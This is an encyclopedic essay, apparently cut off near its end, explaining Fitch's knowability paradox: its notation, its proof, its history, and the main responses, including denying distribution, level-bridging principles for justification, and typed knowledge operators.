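# The knowability paradox and whether an idealized reasoner could know every truth

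## The claim that every truth can be known

The knowability paradox, also called Fitch's paradox or the Church–Fitch paradox, is a short proof that if every truth can be known, then every truth is in fact known by someone at some time. This is a problem for the many philosophers who have believed that every truth can be known, because almost nobody believes that every truth is known. The American logician Frederic Fitch published the proof in 1963. He got the core of the argument from another logician, Alonzo Church, and used it in trying to define what makes something valuable, a purpose that most of the later literature ignores.

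Whether every truth can be known depends a lot on what "can be known" means. For example, the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died in 44 BC was either even or odd. Presumably nobody counted them. A crowd burned the body within days, and no surviving evidence could settle the question now. So one of the two answers is true, but nobody has ever known which, and nobody ever will.

Philosophers who ask whether every truth can be known usually mean whether someone could have known it, even if the chance to find out has passed. Nobody can now find out how many hairs a person had on a particular morning in the past if the evidence is gone, but a servant could have counted them at the time. *Quantum epistemology and constructivism* (2020) gives a similar example, in which someone flips a coin and puts it back in a pocket without looking. Anyone there could have seen how the coin landed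 before it went into the pocket, but nobody can find out afterwards.

The claim doesn't specify who must be able to know every truth. *Concepts of Knowability* (Heylen and Morales Carbonell, 2023) quotes Saul Kripke's question about a related notion, where he asked for whom the knowledge was supposed to be possible: "For God? For the Martians? Or just for people with minds like ours?" Caesar's servant needs only ordinary abilities, but someone who wanted to know the position of every atom in Caesar's hair would need much greater ones. If an all-knowing God counts, every truth is knowable and the claim is uninformative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) places the interesting notion somewhere between what God would know and what humans actually know, but concedes that it remains elusive.

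### Notation

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is true or false. The letters p and q stand for propositions. Kp means that someone knows that p at some time, past, present or future, so a discovery made in the year 3000 is enough to make Kp true. ◊p means that p is possible, or true in at least one possible situation, where a possible situation is a way things could have gone. □p means that p is necessary, or true in every possible situation. "Possible" here does not mean "might be true, for all anyone can tell".

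Suppose, for the sake of the example, that Caesar's hairs were even in number, and let p be the proposition that they were. Two situations then look like this:

| | What happened | What could have happened |
|---|---|---|
| A servant counts the hairs | no | yes |
| p (the number is even) | true | true |
| Kp (someone at some time knows that p) | false | true |
| ◊Kp (it is possible that someone knows that p) | true | true |

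The bottom left entry shows that ◊Kp is true in the left-hand situation even though nobody there knows that p, because someone knows it in the right-hand situation. The table does not make p necessary, since it omits other possible situations. In one of them, Caesar loses one more hair that morning and the number is odd.

In the right-hand column the number of hairs stays the same, but ◊K doesn't guarantee that. Heylen and Morales Carbonell give an example: one of them has one sister but could have had two, and if he had had two and counted them, he would have known it. So it is possible for him to know that he has two sisters, although he actually has one. In English we would hardly call that "knowable". This looseness does no harm as long as the discussion starts from true propositions, but it shows that what someone knows in another situation may be about that situation and not ours.

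The proof uses four more symbols. ¬p means that p is not the case, p ∧ q means that both p and q are the case, p → q means that if p then q, and ∀p means "for every proposition p". If p is the proposition that the number of Caesar's hairs was even, then p ∧ ¬Kp means that the number was even and nobody ever knows that it was. A statement of this form is called a Fitch conjunction, and the proof is about what would follow if somebody knew one.

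### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The omniscience principle is the claim that every truth is known:

∀p (p → Kp)

Caesar's hairs are enough to refute it, on any ordinary view of who the knowers are. Strictly, the principle does not call for one all-knowing person, since one truth may be known to Ann and another to Bob. With a finite number of knowers, though, the difference disappears, by an argument of the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone's that Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, sets out. Suppose that Ann and Bob are the only people there ever are, that Ann never knows some truth p, and that Bob never knows some truth q. Then "p and q" is a truth too, so by the omniscience principle one of them knows it. It can't be Ann, who would then know p, and it can't be Bob, who would then know q. So one of the two must know everything after all. (Fan thinks the argument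 fails, because two propositions that people can grasp may have a conjunction that they can't.)

The knowability principle is weaker, or looks weaker. It is the claim that each truth could be known by someone:

∀p (p → ◊Kp)

The claim that every truth can be known has seemed modest because it requires only that each truth be known in some possible situation, and the situation can differ from truth to truth. The number of hairs on Caesar's head is not a counterexample, because a servant could have counted them. Another truth might have been discovered if a geologist had dug in a different valley.

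Possible omniscience is the claim that all truths could be known together:

◊∀p (p → Kp)

This claim has the same symbols in a different order, but it requires a single possible situation in which every proposition true in that situation is known there. On the face of it, the knowability principle doesn't support this, just as the fact that any ticket in a lottery could win doesn't imply that all of them could win together.

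Heylen's *Factive knowability and the problem of possible omniscience* (2018) gives good examples of how large the gap is, though it concerns a close relative of possible omniscience, in which some possible situation contains knowledge of everything true in the actual one. One example is whether a given planet has liquid water. For any one planet, it is at least conceivable that someone could go and look, however difficult that might be. Finding out for all the billions of planets in our galaxy would be vastly harder, and if the universe contains infinitely many planets, no finite group of finite knowers could do it. Prime numbers are another example. Someone could check that any given prime is prime, but Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, and a finite knower can carry out only finitely many checks. Heylen concludes that possible omniscience is an unacceptable consequence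 for anyone who wants a notion of knowability suited to creatures like us. I see no quick way to answer the planet example, but the prime example can be answered because K requires only that someone know each truth at some time, so an endless succession of mathematicians could check the primes one by one.

The possibility of omniscience does not support the knowability principle either. Suppose Caesar actually had an even number of hairs, and imagine a situation in which he had an odd number and somebody knew every truth. Nobody in that situation would know that the number was even, because it would be odd. So even if someone could know every truth in some possible situation, it would not follow from this alone that every actual truth can be known.

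In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and could calculate the whole past and future from them. In *Constructing the World*, Chalmers (2012) develops this idea into what he calls a scrutability thesis, which says that there is a limited set of basic truths such that, for every truth p, an ideal reasoner would be in a position to know that if the basic truths hold, then p. Laplace's set was too small, since quantum mechanics seems to leave the future open even given the complete present. Chalmers adds facts about the rest of space and time, about conscious experience, and about where and when the reasoner is. He also requires that the basic truths use only a small range of vocabulary and that they not encode all the truths of English in the digits of a single number.

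The number of hairs Caesar had on the Ides of March is scrutable but not knowable, at least in the stricter sense of "can be known". A reasoner given a complete account of where every particle was that day should be able to work out the number. Nobody will ever have such an account, and Chalmers thinks that nobody could know the full set of basic truths to be true. The scrutability thesis doesn't require anyone to know them, because it concerns only what follows from those truths, not how anyone would learn them.

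### Who has tied truth to knowledge, and why

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained truth as the opinion on which all who investigate are fated to agree in the end. He anticipated the difficulty about Caesar, or a similar one, when he considered the "minute facts of history, forgotten never to be recovered". He answered that it is unphilosophical to suppose of any clear question that investigation would never answer it, if people carried it far enough. His example was the composition of the stars, which a few years earlier had seemed impossible to learn. The comparison is not entirely fair, because starlight still reaches us and carries evidence, whereas another million years of research may turn up nothing about Caesar's scalp. Claiming only that a servant could have counted the hairs requires much less optimism than Peirce's view.

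Dabay (2016), in *Knowability, the end of inquiry, and epistemic hope*, explains how the view attributed to Peirce leads to the knowability principle. The view is about what people would believe if they inquired for long enough, so it must be possible for them to believe each truth, and a true belief reached by proper inquiry counts as knowledge. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, doubts whether Peirce held quite the doctrine that now carries his name.

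Hilary Putnam reached a similar position a century later by arguing against an opposing view. In *Realism and Reason* he described a picture on which truth has no essential connection with evidence, so that even a theory that passed every test we could devise might be false, for instance because we are brains in a vat. Putnam's alternative, internal realism, made truth a matter of what we would be justified in believing under ideal conditions. *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect* (2018) dates this phase from about 1976 to the end of the 1980s, after which he gave the view up. The ideal conditions could be ordinary. For the statement that there is a chair in his study, they amount to being in the study with the lights on. Putnam expressly did not mean a single final state of science in which every question is answered. In the terms used above, he wanted something like the knowability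 principle without possible omniscience.

The British philosopher Michael Dummett argued that people learn what a sentence means by learning what counts for and against it. He doubted that this could teach them to grasp a truth that no evidence could ever reveal. His view, anti-realism, is that every truth could in principle be known. The idea is older in mathematics, and perhaps more natural there. Constructivists hold that a mathematical statement is true only because some construction proves it, and someone could know the result by going through the proof. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) treats the knowability of all truths as part of what truth means for intuitionists, the best-known school of constructivists.

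Supporters of the knowability principle had different aims, but many of them disliked scepticism. The sceptic insists that there may be truths we can never know. Someone who accepts the knowability principle can reply that a "truth" nobody could know even in principle is not a truth, and that the sceptic has failed to describe anything. The principle also leaves room for discovery, since a truth can be knowable even if nobody knows it yet or ever will. George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century idealist, believed that God perceives everything, so for him the omniscience principle is also true. The others could not accept the omniscience principle, because it removes the difference between what people could find out and what they do find out.

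### Why theories of value are involved

People often want things because they lack information. A diner who doesn't know that the satay contains peanuts, to which she is allergic, may want it even though it is bad for her. A natural way to handle such cases is to define her good by what she would want if she knew the facts, and several philosophers have defined it by what she would want if she were fully informed. Fitch's paper contains a definition of this general kind, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he published the proof to protect it. But "fully informed" can mean several of the things this section has distinguished. If it means that the diner knows every truth at once, the definition requires even more than possible omniscience, since one person has to know everything. If it means that she could learn any given truth, the definition requires something closer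 to the knowability principle. A more modest theorist might require only that she reason faultlessly from a stock of facts about food and allergies. If nobody could have the required information, applying the definition means asking what she would want in an impossible situation, and it is far from obvious that this question has an answer.

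## The Church–Fitch proof step by step

The universe could have contained no living things, and then it would have been true that nobody ever knows anything. Nobody could possibly know this, because anyone who knew it would make it false. *Unknowable Truths* (Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri, 2024) uses this kind of case against the view that the knowability principle is necessarily true, and so true of lifeless universes as well. The case does not refute the principle as a claim about our own universe, which does contain people who know things. Church and Fitch's argument shows that our universe has an unknowable truth, provided it has at least one truth that nobody ever knows.

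### The derivation

Two of the rules in the proof are about knowledge. Factivity is the rule that people know only truths, so Kp gives p. Someone may be certain that Caesar died in Egypt but can't know it, because Caesar died in Rome. Distribution is the rule that whoever knows a conjunction knows each of its parts, so K(p ∧ q) gives both Kp and Kq. Church had doubts about this rule. Reductio is the ordinary rule that an assumption is false if it leads to a contradiction. The other two rules are about necessity. One is that whatever follows from the rules alone is necessary, and the other is that whatever is necessarily false is impossible.

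Part one shows that nobody can know a Fitch conjunction. It doesn't use the knowability principle at all.

| Line | Formula | In words | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Someone at some time knows that p is true and that nobody ever knows it. | Assumption, for reductio |
| 2 | Kp ∧ K¬Kp | Someone knows that p, and someone knows that nobody ever knows that p. | Distribution, from 1 |
| 3 | Kp ∧ ¬Kp | Someone knows that p, and nobody ever knows that p. | Factivity, from the right half of 2 |
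| 4 | ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Nobody ever knows the Fitch conjunction. | Reductio, from 1–3 |
| 5 | □¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Necessarily, nobody ever knows it. | Necessity of theorems, from 4 |
| 6 | ¬◊K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | It is not possible that anyone ever knows it. | From "necessarily not" to "not possibly", from 5 |

Line 5 can say that line 4 holds necessarily because line 4 doesn't depend on any contingent fact. We couldn't conclude that it is necessarily raining from the fact that it is raining. But the only assumption behind line 4 was line 1, which the reductio discharged, so the same argument would work in any possible situation. This does require factivity and distribution to hold necessarily, and Goodsell and colleagues include that condition in their statement of the theorem.

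The proof needs only a weak logic of possibility. Cowling (2010), in a review of *New Essays on the Knowability Paradox*, lists the strong system S5 among the assumptions, but no line above uses the rule S5 is known for, that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. Fan also mentions a shorter proof, due to Johan van Benthem, which keeps the possibility sign throughout. If it were possible to know a Fitch conjunction, then by distribution and factivity a contradiction would be possible, but no contradiction is possible.

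Part two brings in the knowability principle.

| Line | Formula | In words | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | ∀p (p → ◊Kp) | Every truth can be known. | Assumption: the knowability principle |
| 8 | (p ∧ ¬Kp) → ◊K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | If the Fitch conjunction is true, someone could know it. | From 7, with the Fitch conjunction in place of p |
| 9 | ¬(p ∧ ¬Kp) | The Fitch conjunction is not true. | From 6 and 8 |
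| 10 | p → Kp | If p is true, someone at some time knows it. | Classical logic, from 9 |
| 11 | ∀p (p → Kp) | Every truth is known. | From 10, since p could be any proposition |

The proof applies the knowability principle only once, at line 8, to the Fitch conjunction rather than to p. Most defenders of the principle object to this line. Others object to the step from line 9 to line 10, which is valid in classical logic but not in the intuitionistic logic that many constructivists use.

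Let p again be the claim that Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died. Suppose a historian in the year 3000 knows both that the number was even and that nobody ever knows that it was even. Since she knows that the number was even, somebody knows it. But she can know only what is true, so it must also be true that nobody ever knows it. This is a contradiction, so there can't be such a historian. Better evidence wouldn't help her. If she found a reliable count made by Caesar's barber, she would learn that the number was even, which would make it false that nobody ever knows it.

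The word "ever" matters here. The historian could know that the number was even and that nobody knew it in 2000. She could also know that the number was even and that her colleague will never find out. The problem arises only when the second half of the sentence covers everyone at every time, including the person who is supposed to know it.

If the number was even and nobody ever knows that it was, the knowability principle implies that somebody could know both of these facts together. But we have just seen that nobody could. So if the number was even, somebody at some time knows that it was. The same argument shows that if the number was odd, somebody at some time knows that it was. The number was one or the other, so somebody at some time knows which. The proof doesn't show who this person is or how they found out, which seems a good reason to doubt the principle rather than accept that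 such a person exists.

### A model with two situations

The two situations compared earlier can serve as a small model of the proof. The number of hairs is even in both, but only one has a servant to count them. Adding the Fitch conjunction to the table makes it easier to see which truth is unknowable.

| | Nobody counts | A servant counts |
|---|---|---|
| p | true | true |
| Kp | false | true |
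| p ∧ ¬Kp | true | false |
| K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | false | false |
| ◊Kp | true | true |
| ◊K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | false | false |

As before, p is knowable in the left column because somebody knows it in the right column. The Fitch conjunction p ∧ ¬Kp is also true on the left, but nobody knows it in either column. Knowing it would require knowing p, which nobody on the left does. The conjunction is false on the right, and so can't be known there, because the servant counted and therefore knows p.

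Who knows what is an assumption of this model. A fuller model would explain the ignorance on the left by adding a third situation, in which the number was odd, that the people on the left can't rule out. The Fitch conjunction would be false there too, so nobody there would know it either. Part one of the proof shows that adding more situations will never produce one in which somebody knows the conjunction.

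Each half of the Fitch conjunction can be known separately. The servant could have known that the number was even. A historian can know that nobody ever knows that it was, if she has good reason to think that nobody counted and that the evidence is gone. In fact she can know something more surprising. She can know that exactly one of these two statements is true:

- The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was even.
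- The number was odd, and nobody ever knows that it was odd.

She can also see from the proof that whichever statement is true is unknowable. So a person can know that there are unknowable truths, and even narrow one down to two candidates, without being able to know which candidate is true.

### What follows and what does not

The result has two equivalent forms. In the formulas below, ⊢ means that the right-hand side can be proved from the left-hand side. If every truth can be known, then every truth is known:

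∀p (p → ◊Kp) ⊢ ∀p (p → Kp)

And if there is a truth that nobody ever knows, then there is a truth that nobody could know:

∃p (p ∧ ¬Kp) ⊢ ∃p (p ∧ ¬◊Kp)

People usually call the first form the paradox. The second is Theorem 5 of Fitch (1963), *A Logical Analysis of Some Value Concepts*. The two are equivalent because each is the contrapositive of the other, and "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A".

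Bjerring (2011), in *Review of Joe Salerno's (ed) New Essays on the Knowability Paradox*, gives a good example of the second form. Suppose that one day in 1444 a fly in the Australian desert lost a wing, and that nobody ever knows it. This seems like bad luck, since someone might have been standing there. But it follows that no amount of luck could have let anyone know a further truth, namely that the fly lost its wing and nobody ever knows it. The reverse inference is trivial, since nobody knows a truth that nobody could know. So there are unknown truths if and only if there are unknowable ones.

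Bjerring also writes that the knowability principle and the existence of unknown truths together entail that every truth is known. This is correct but misleading. Those two premises contradict each other, so in classical logic they entail anything. The knowability principle alone entails that every truth is known.

If p is a truth that nobody ever knows, the proof shows that nobody could know *that p is a truth that nobody ever knows*, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. The proof doesn't show that p itself is unknowable, whether p is about the fly's accident, the number of Caesar's hairs, or any other ordinary fact. There may be facts about distant galaxies or other people's experiences that nobody could discover, but showing that would take a different argument.

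The proof also does not produce a question that nobody could answer. A servant who counted Caesar's hairs could have answered the question "Did Caesar have an even number of hairs without anybody ever knowing it?", and the correct answer would then have been "no". If the answer is "yes", however, nobody can know that it is.

The proof also doesn't rule out possible omniscience, the claim that there could be a situation in which every truth is known. In such a situation every Fitch conjunction would be false, because no truth would be unknown, so there would be no true Fitch conjunction to know. Cowling glosses the knowability principle as the claim that it is possible "that every true proposition be known by someone". Read literally, that is possible omniscience. Given that some truths are unknown, the proof instead refutes the claim that each actual truth could be known, even if each in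 a different situation.

### Other operators

The proof uses only two facts about knowledge, factivity and distribution. As Fan notes, Fitch already saw that it works for any operator with these two features. Goodsell and colleagues give the general version as a theorem about any property X of propositions. Suppose it is necessary both that only truths have X and that whenever a conjunction has X, so do both of its parts. Then if some truth lacks X, some truth couldn't have X.

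The proof is the same as before. Take a truth p that lacks X. Then "p, and p lacks X" is also true. If this conjunction had X, then both p and "p lacks X" would have X. But only truths have X, so p would also lack X, which is a contradiction. Therefore the conjunction can't have X.

One operator of this kind is "Ann knows that". If p is a truth that Ann never knows, then "p, and Ann never knows that p" is a truth that she couldn't know, though Bob may know it. So everyone who is not omniscient has at least one truth that they can't know, though it may be a different truth for each of them. The original version is the special case in which K means that someone at some time knows, so the corresponding truth is one that no one could know.

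The proof also works for operators that have nothing to do with minds. Take the property of being a truth stated in a certain encyclopedia, and suppose that stating a conjunction counts as stating both parts. The seemingly harmless claim that every truth could have been stated in some edition then implies that the encyclopedia already states every truth. Suppose it leaves out some truth p. Then it is also true that p is the case and the encyclopedia doesn't state p. No possible edition could truthfully state that conjunction, because doing so would include stating p, which would make the second part false.

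The proof also applies to what God brings about. If God brings it about that p, then p is true, and plausibly whoever brings about a conjunction brings about both parts. Many believers would like to hold that God could have brought about anything that happens but leaves some things to human choice. By the same proof, if God could have brought about each truth, then God brought about every truth, including human choices. Believers can question whether bringing about a conjunction requires bringing about both parts, and Fan cites Ghislain Guigon and Lloyd Humberstone, who do. Fara (2010), in *Knowability and the capacity to know*, also generalizes the argument and concludes that the questions it raises are not peculiar to knowledge or belief.

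### Is it a paradox?

Fitch's theorem attracted little attention until W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn revived it in 1976. According to Percival (2007), in a review of Kvanvig's *The Knowability Paradox*, an anonymous referee told them about the proof, as another had told Fitch. Hart and McGinn took it to refute verificationism. In 1979 Hart called it an "unjustly neglected logical gem". J. L. Mackie and Richard Routley saw difficulties with this use of the proof but agreed that not every truth is knowable. Florio and Murzi, in *The Paradox of Idealisation*, report that many solutions have been proposed since the rediscovery.

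Timothy Williamson thinks there is nothing to solve. He says the result conflicts with certain philosophical theories but not with common sense. A paradox usually derives a conclusion almost nobody can accept from premises almost everyone finds obvious. Here the troublesome premise is the knowability principle, and most people have never held any view about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Williamson calls the result an "embarrassment" to anti-realists, who for a long time overlooked a simple counterexample to their thesis.

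The label "paradox" has some practical importance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* observes that calling a problem a paradox tends to isolate it from the rest of our inquiries. If the proof is a paradox, an anti-realist can reasonably keep her view and wait for someone to find the mistake, but if it is an ordinary refutation, she has to change her view now.

Jonathan Kvanvig disagrees with Williamson, but not on behalf of anti-realists. In *The Knowability Paradox* (2006), he argues that the proof raises two problems, one for anti-realism and one for everybody. Everybody should think that "every truth can be known" is a weaker claim than "every truth is known", because what can happen differs from what does happen. Yet the proof makes the two claims logically equivalent. For Kvanvig, this threatens "some of our deepest modal convictions" (quoted by Percival).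 He wants either a flaw in the proof or an explanation that makes the loss of the distinction tolerable. That is why, in *Restriction Strategies for Knowability*, he calls the most common reply, which exempts Fitch conjunctions from the principle, a non-starter. According to Bjerring, he objects that this exemption blocks the argument without diagnosing anything wrong with it.

Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno raise a related worry about moderate anti-realism in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A moderate anti-realist wants to say that truth depends on what people could find out, while an extreme idealist says that there is no truth beyond what people do find out. Although these positions look different, they are logically equivalent if the moderate one is the knowability principle, and the moderate then seems to have no way of stating her view.

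The claim that *every* truth is knowable is equivalent to the claim that *every* truth is known, but "knowable" and "known" are not themselves equivalent. In the two-situation model, p is knowable in the left-hand situation but not known there.

This can happen with ordinary properties. Being at least as tall as the average child in your class is different from being exactly as tall as the average. But if every child in the class is at least as tall as the average, then every child is exactly as tall as the average, because a child above the average would require another child below it. The two properties are still distinct. In the same way, if there is a truth that nobody knows, there is another truth that nobody could know.

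Carrie Jenkins gave Kvanvig a similar answer in *The Mystery of the Disappearing Diamond* (2005). She explains that nothing of the form "p, and nobody knows that p" is knowable. So if every truth is knowable, nothing of that form is true, which means that every truth is known. She suspects that Kvanvig would accept this as an explanation of why one claim implies the other, but not of why the word "possibly" can be dropped. She asks what this explanation lacks and whether we have any reason to expect a better one. Perhaps it is just a sort of coincidence that the conclusion looks like the premise with "possibly" crossed out.

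Jenkins thinks our surprise needs explaining, and she offers two reasons for it. First, when people hear "all truths are knowable", they think of truths about things like hairs, planets and prime numbers, not of Fitch conjunctions. Second, philosophers tend to hear the sentence as a claim that reality is accessible to us, which she thinks doesn't imply that every truth is known. On her view, the knowability principle expresses that claim badly. This would also answer Brogaard and Salerno, provided that anti-realists can find a better way to express the claim.

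A reader of Jenkins's post objected that a good defence of anti-realism should explain what goes wrong in every case of this kind. For example, by the same reasoning, if I could recognize any truth at ten o'clock tomorrow morning, I will recognize every truth then. Jenkins replied that nothing goes wrong in these cases, though she agreed that a fully general explanation of why something *seems* to go wrong would be worth having. Percival also sides against Kvanvig. He finds nothing paradoxical in the observation that nobody could ever know something of the form "q, but no one ever knows it", and thinks it explains the result.

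Later work makes it less likely that the vanishing "possibly" is a coincidence. San, in *Disappearing Diamonds*, a title that borrows Jenkins's phrase for the vanishing ◊, proves a series of similar results. One concerns what people know about their own knowledge. Consider two claims that sound very weak:

- If you know something, it is logically possible that you know that you know it.
- If you don't know something, it is logically possible that you know that you don't know it.

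Given some modest assumptions, the two claims together imply the same claims without "it is logically possible that". So whenever you don't know something, you know that you don't. Almost every philosopher rejects this conclusion, since people are often unaware of their ignorance.

Another of San's results concerns an ideally reflective believer who must trust her own beliefs. For every p, she necessarily believes that if she believes p, then p is true. She could still be wrong about many things. But suppose we add a principle that sounds safe, that whatever she *necessarily* believes is true. Then for every p, if she believes p, p is true, so none of her beliefs can be false.

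This case has the same cause as Fitch's. A principle about belief or knowledge sounds modest because we test it on ordinary propositions, but it covers all propositions, including those about belief or knowledge. This seems to be at least a large part of the general explanation that Jenkins's reader asked for, and it doesn't require any fault in the proof.

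## What the proof assumes about knowledge and propositions

The Church–Fitch proof assumes distribution, factivity and, less obviously, that the knowability principle covers Fitch conjunctions. Defenders of the principle have attacked all three assumptions. If any of these attacks succeeds, Fitch's published proof fails, but so far critics of the principle have usually been able to replace the disputed assumption with a weaker one.

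### Knowing a conjunction without knowing its parts

Church was the first person to doubt distribution. In the 1945 referee report in which he gave Fitch the argument, he also suggested this doubt as a way to resist it. He argued that no psychological law makes people believe the consequences of what they believe. Only a fool would miss the obvious ones, but "it is an empirical fact that there are fools", and one of them might believe a conjunction without believing either part. Goodsell and colleagues, who quote the report, think this is a strong objection.

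A person needn't be foolish to know a conjunction without knowing its halves. Jago (2010), in *Closure on Knowability*, imagines Fred, who has just finished a proof by contradiction and so knows its conclusion. Fred hasn't noticed that the conclusion is a conjunction, and he hasn't yet inferred either half. Williamson adds that distraction or sudden death can always stop someone before the next inference. If Fred dies at this point and nobody else ever considers the matter, somebody has known the conjunction but nobody ever knows either half.

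Jago thinks that this is no help to the anti-realist, because Fred needed only two more lines. He proposes a weaker principle, that if somebody knows a conjunction, it is at least possible for people to know both parts:

K(p ∧ q) → ◊(Kp ∧ Kq)

Knowledge is factive, so it is impossible for anyone to know p while someone knows that nobody ever knows p. The weaker principle then implies that nobody knows the Fitch conjunction, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

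The weaker principle is doubtful for the very conjunction the proof uses. Goodsell and colleagues point out that someone might know a conjunction with a part that would become false if he tried to infer it. The Fitch conjunction closely resembles their case. Suppose Fred somehow knows that p is true and nobody ever knows it, but hasn't inferred either half on its own. If he then inferred p, he would know p, and the other half would be false. So he could not come to know both halves by inferring them.

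Williamson's repairs avoid distribution altogether. In 1993 he strengthened the knowability principle, so that for any true conjunction people could know all the parts at once. But as Jago says, an anti-realist may simply refuse to accept anything stronger than the principle she started with. Williamson's later argument leaves the principle alone. It starts from a truth p that isn't part of any conjunction anybody ever knows. The number of Caesar's hairs presumably provides one, since people know many conjunctions about Caesar but none that includes whether the number was even. Now take this statement:

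- p, and nobody ever knows a conjunction that has p as a part.

The statement is true. If somebody knew it, she would know a conjunction that has p as a part. But only truths can be known (factivity), so the whole statement would be true, including its claim that nobody knows such a conjunction. This is a contradiction, so nobody could know the statement. The argument does not assume that anyone who knows a conjunction also knows its parts (distribution), so it works however many people know conjunctions without knowing their parts.

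The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Robert Nozick among those who deny distribution, though his reason was different. On Nozick's theory, you know something only if you wouldn't believe it if it were false. Suppose Ann believes that she is at her desk and is not a brain in a vat. If this conjunction were false, it would be because she had gone to the kitchen, and then she wouldn't believe it. So her belief in the conjunction passes the test, but her belief that she isn't a brain in a vat fails, because a brain in a vat would believe the same thing.

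Church's defence fails for an idealized reasoner, who by definition draws every obvious consequence of what she knows. She is not a fool, and if she draws the consequences immediately, she can't die before doing so. Nozick's objection still applies, because Ann made no error in reasoning and better logic wouldn't change what she would believe in a vat. But many philosophers count this implication against Nozick's theory, and Williamson's argument works even if Nozick was right.

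Idealizing the knower makes things worse for the knowability principle. Let K mean "an ideal reasoner at some time knows that". Distribution then holds by stipulation, and the proof shows that if an ideal reasoner could know each truth, then an ideal reasoner does know each truth. The ordinary omniscience principle fails only for neglected facts, such as the number of Caesar's hairs. But presumably there are no ideal reasoners, in which case the idealized version fails for every fact.

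### Belief and justification in place of knowledge

Almost everyone accepts that people can know only truths. But a rational belief can be false, so a defender of the knowability principle might retreat to the claim that every truth is one that somebody could rationally believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites versions of the paradox about rational belief from Mackie, Dorothy Edgington, Neil Tennant and Crispin Wright. Suppose someone rationally believes "p, and nobody ever rationally believes that p". Then she rationally believes p. If she is at all reflective, she can tell that she does, so it isn't rational for her to believe that nobody does. If so, nobody could rationally believe the conjunction, and the rest of the proof shows that every truth is one that somebody rationally believes.

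This assumes that a rational person is right about what she believes. In *Fitch's Paradox and Level-Bridging Principles*, San uses an example from Daniel Greco to question whether believers in general are. John sincerely argues that men and women are equally intelligent. But he seldom thinks the women he knows are as intelligent as the men, pays less attention to them in discussions, and is more surprised when one of them has an interesting idea. John seems to believe that women are less intelligent, and also to believe that he doesn't believe this. Christoph Kelp and Duncan Pritchard replace knowability with the claim that, for each truth, somebody could justifiably believe it. According to Bjerring, they avoid the paradox only by allowing a similar mistake, in which someone justifiably believes that she lacks a justified belief in p when she actually has one.

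Denying this is not enough, however. San looks for the weakest assumption that could do the work of factivity, and finds that almost any "level-bridging principle" will do. Such a principle connects claims with different numbers of layers of knowledge, belief or justification. Let Jp mean that Ann has justification for believing p. Here are some examples:

- Jp → p (factivity)
- J¬Jp → ¬Jp (the principle Kelp and Pritchard deny)
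- Jp → JJp (if she has justification, she has justification for thinking so)
- JJp → Jp (if she has justification for thinking that she has justification, she does have it)

Any one of these is enough if we also assume that Ann never has justification for both p and not-p, and that justification for a statement is also justification for what follows logically from it. All of this must hold necessarily.

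The proof is surprisingly simple for the last principle on the list, which looks nothing like factivity. Suppose Ann could have justification for each truth, and consider the statement "p is true, but Ann has justification for believing not-p".

1. If Ann had justification for this statement, she would have justification for p.
2. She would also have justification for thinking that she has justification for not-p. By the principle, she would then have justification for not-p.
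3. She can't have justification for both p and not-p, so she couldn't have justification for the statement.
4. Since she could have justification for any truth, the statement is never true. So there is never a truth p for which she has justification for believing not-p.

In other words, everything Ann has justification for believing is true. We didn't assume that justification is factive, but this follows from the claim that she could have justification for every truth. The original proof now applies and shows that Ann has justification for every truth.

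San concludes that philosophers have misdiagnosed the paradox. Mackie and Kvanvig traced it to factivity, and Fredrik Stjernberg suggested escaping it by denying that knowledge is factive. But Stjernberg would also have to deny every other level-bridging principle for knowledge. Many others have traced the paradox to the oddity of "p, but I don't believe that p", which G. E. Moore made famous. Yet the assumptions about Ann, before we add that she could have justification for every truth, allow her to have justification for "p, and I have no justification for p". So the original contradiction isn't the source of the trouble in her case.

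A principle that bridges two layers yields only a weaker conclusion, for instance that p is true if and only if Ann believes that she believes p. San constructs a model to show that nothing stronger follows. The theorem also assumes consistency, which is plausible for one person's justification but not for "somebody at some time has justification", because Ann may have justification for p while Bob has justification for not-p. The theorem therefore doesn't directly refute the claim that somebody or other could have justification for each truth, but an anti-realist who makes only that claim still has to answer the argument about the reflective believer.

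Alexander (2013), in *An axiomatic version of Fitch's paradox*, tries a milder change. He keeps factivity but doesn't require the knower to know it, and constructs a model in which his version of the paradox doesn't arise. This may not help with the usual version, which assumes that factivity holds in every possible situation but not that anybody knows it does.

### Levels of knowledge

Church also noticed that the argument resembles the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is false". The sentence is false if it is true, and true if it is false. Alfred Tarski's solution replaces the word "true" with a series of words, each of which applies only to sentences that don't contain it or any later word in the series. Church suggested that Fitch might adopt one of the standard solutions to the liar paradox.

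Bernard Linsky and Paseau (2008), in *Fitch's Argument and Typing Knowledge*, apply this idea to knowledge. K₁ applies to propositions that don't involve knowledge, K₂ applies to those and also to propositions about K₁, and so on. The steps that led to a contradiction then look like this:

| Without levels | With levels |
|---|---|
| K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | K₂(p ∧ ¬K₁p) |
| Kp ∧ K¬Kp | K₂p ∧ K₂¬K₁p |
| Kp ∧ ¬Kp | K₂p ∧ ¬K₁p |

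The last line on the left is a contradiction, but the one on the right is consistent as long as somebody can know₂ that p without anybody knowing₁ that p.

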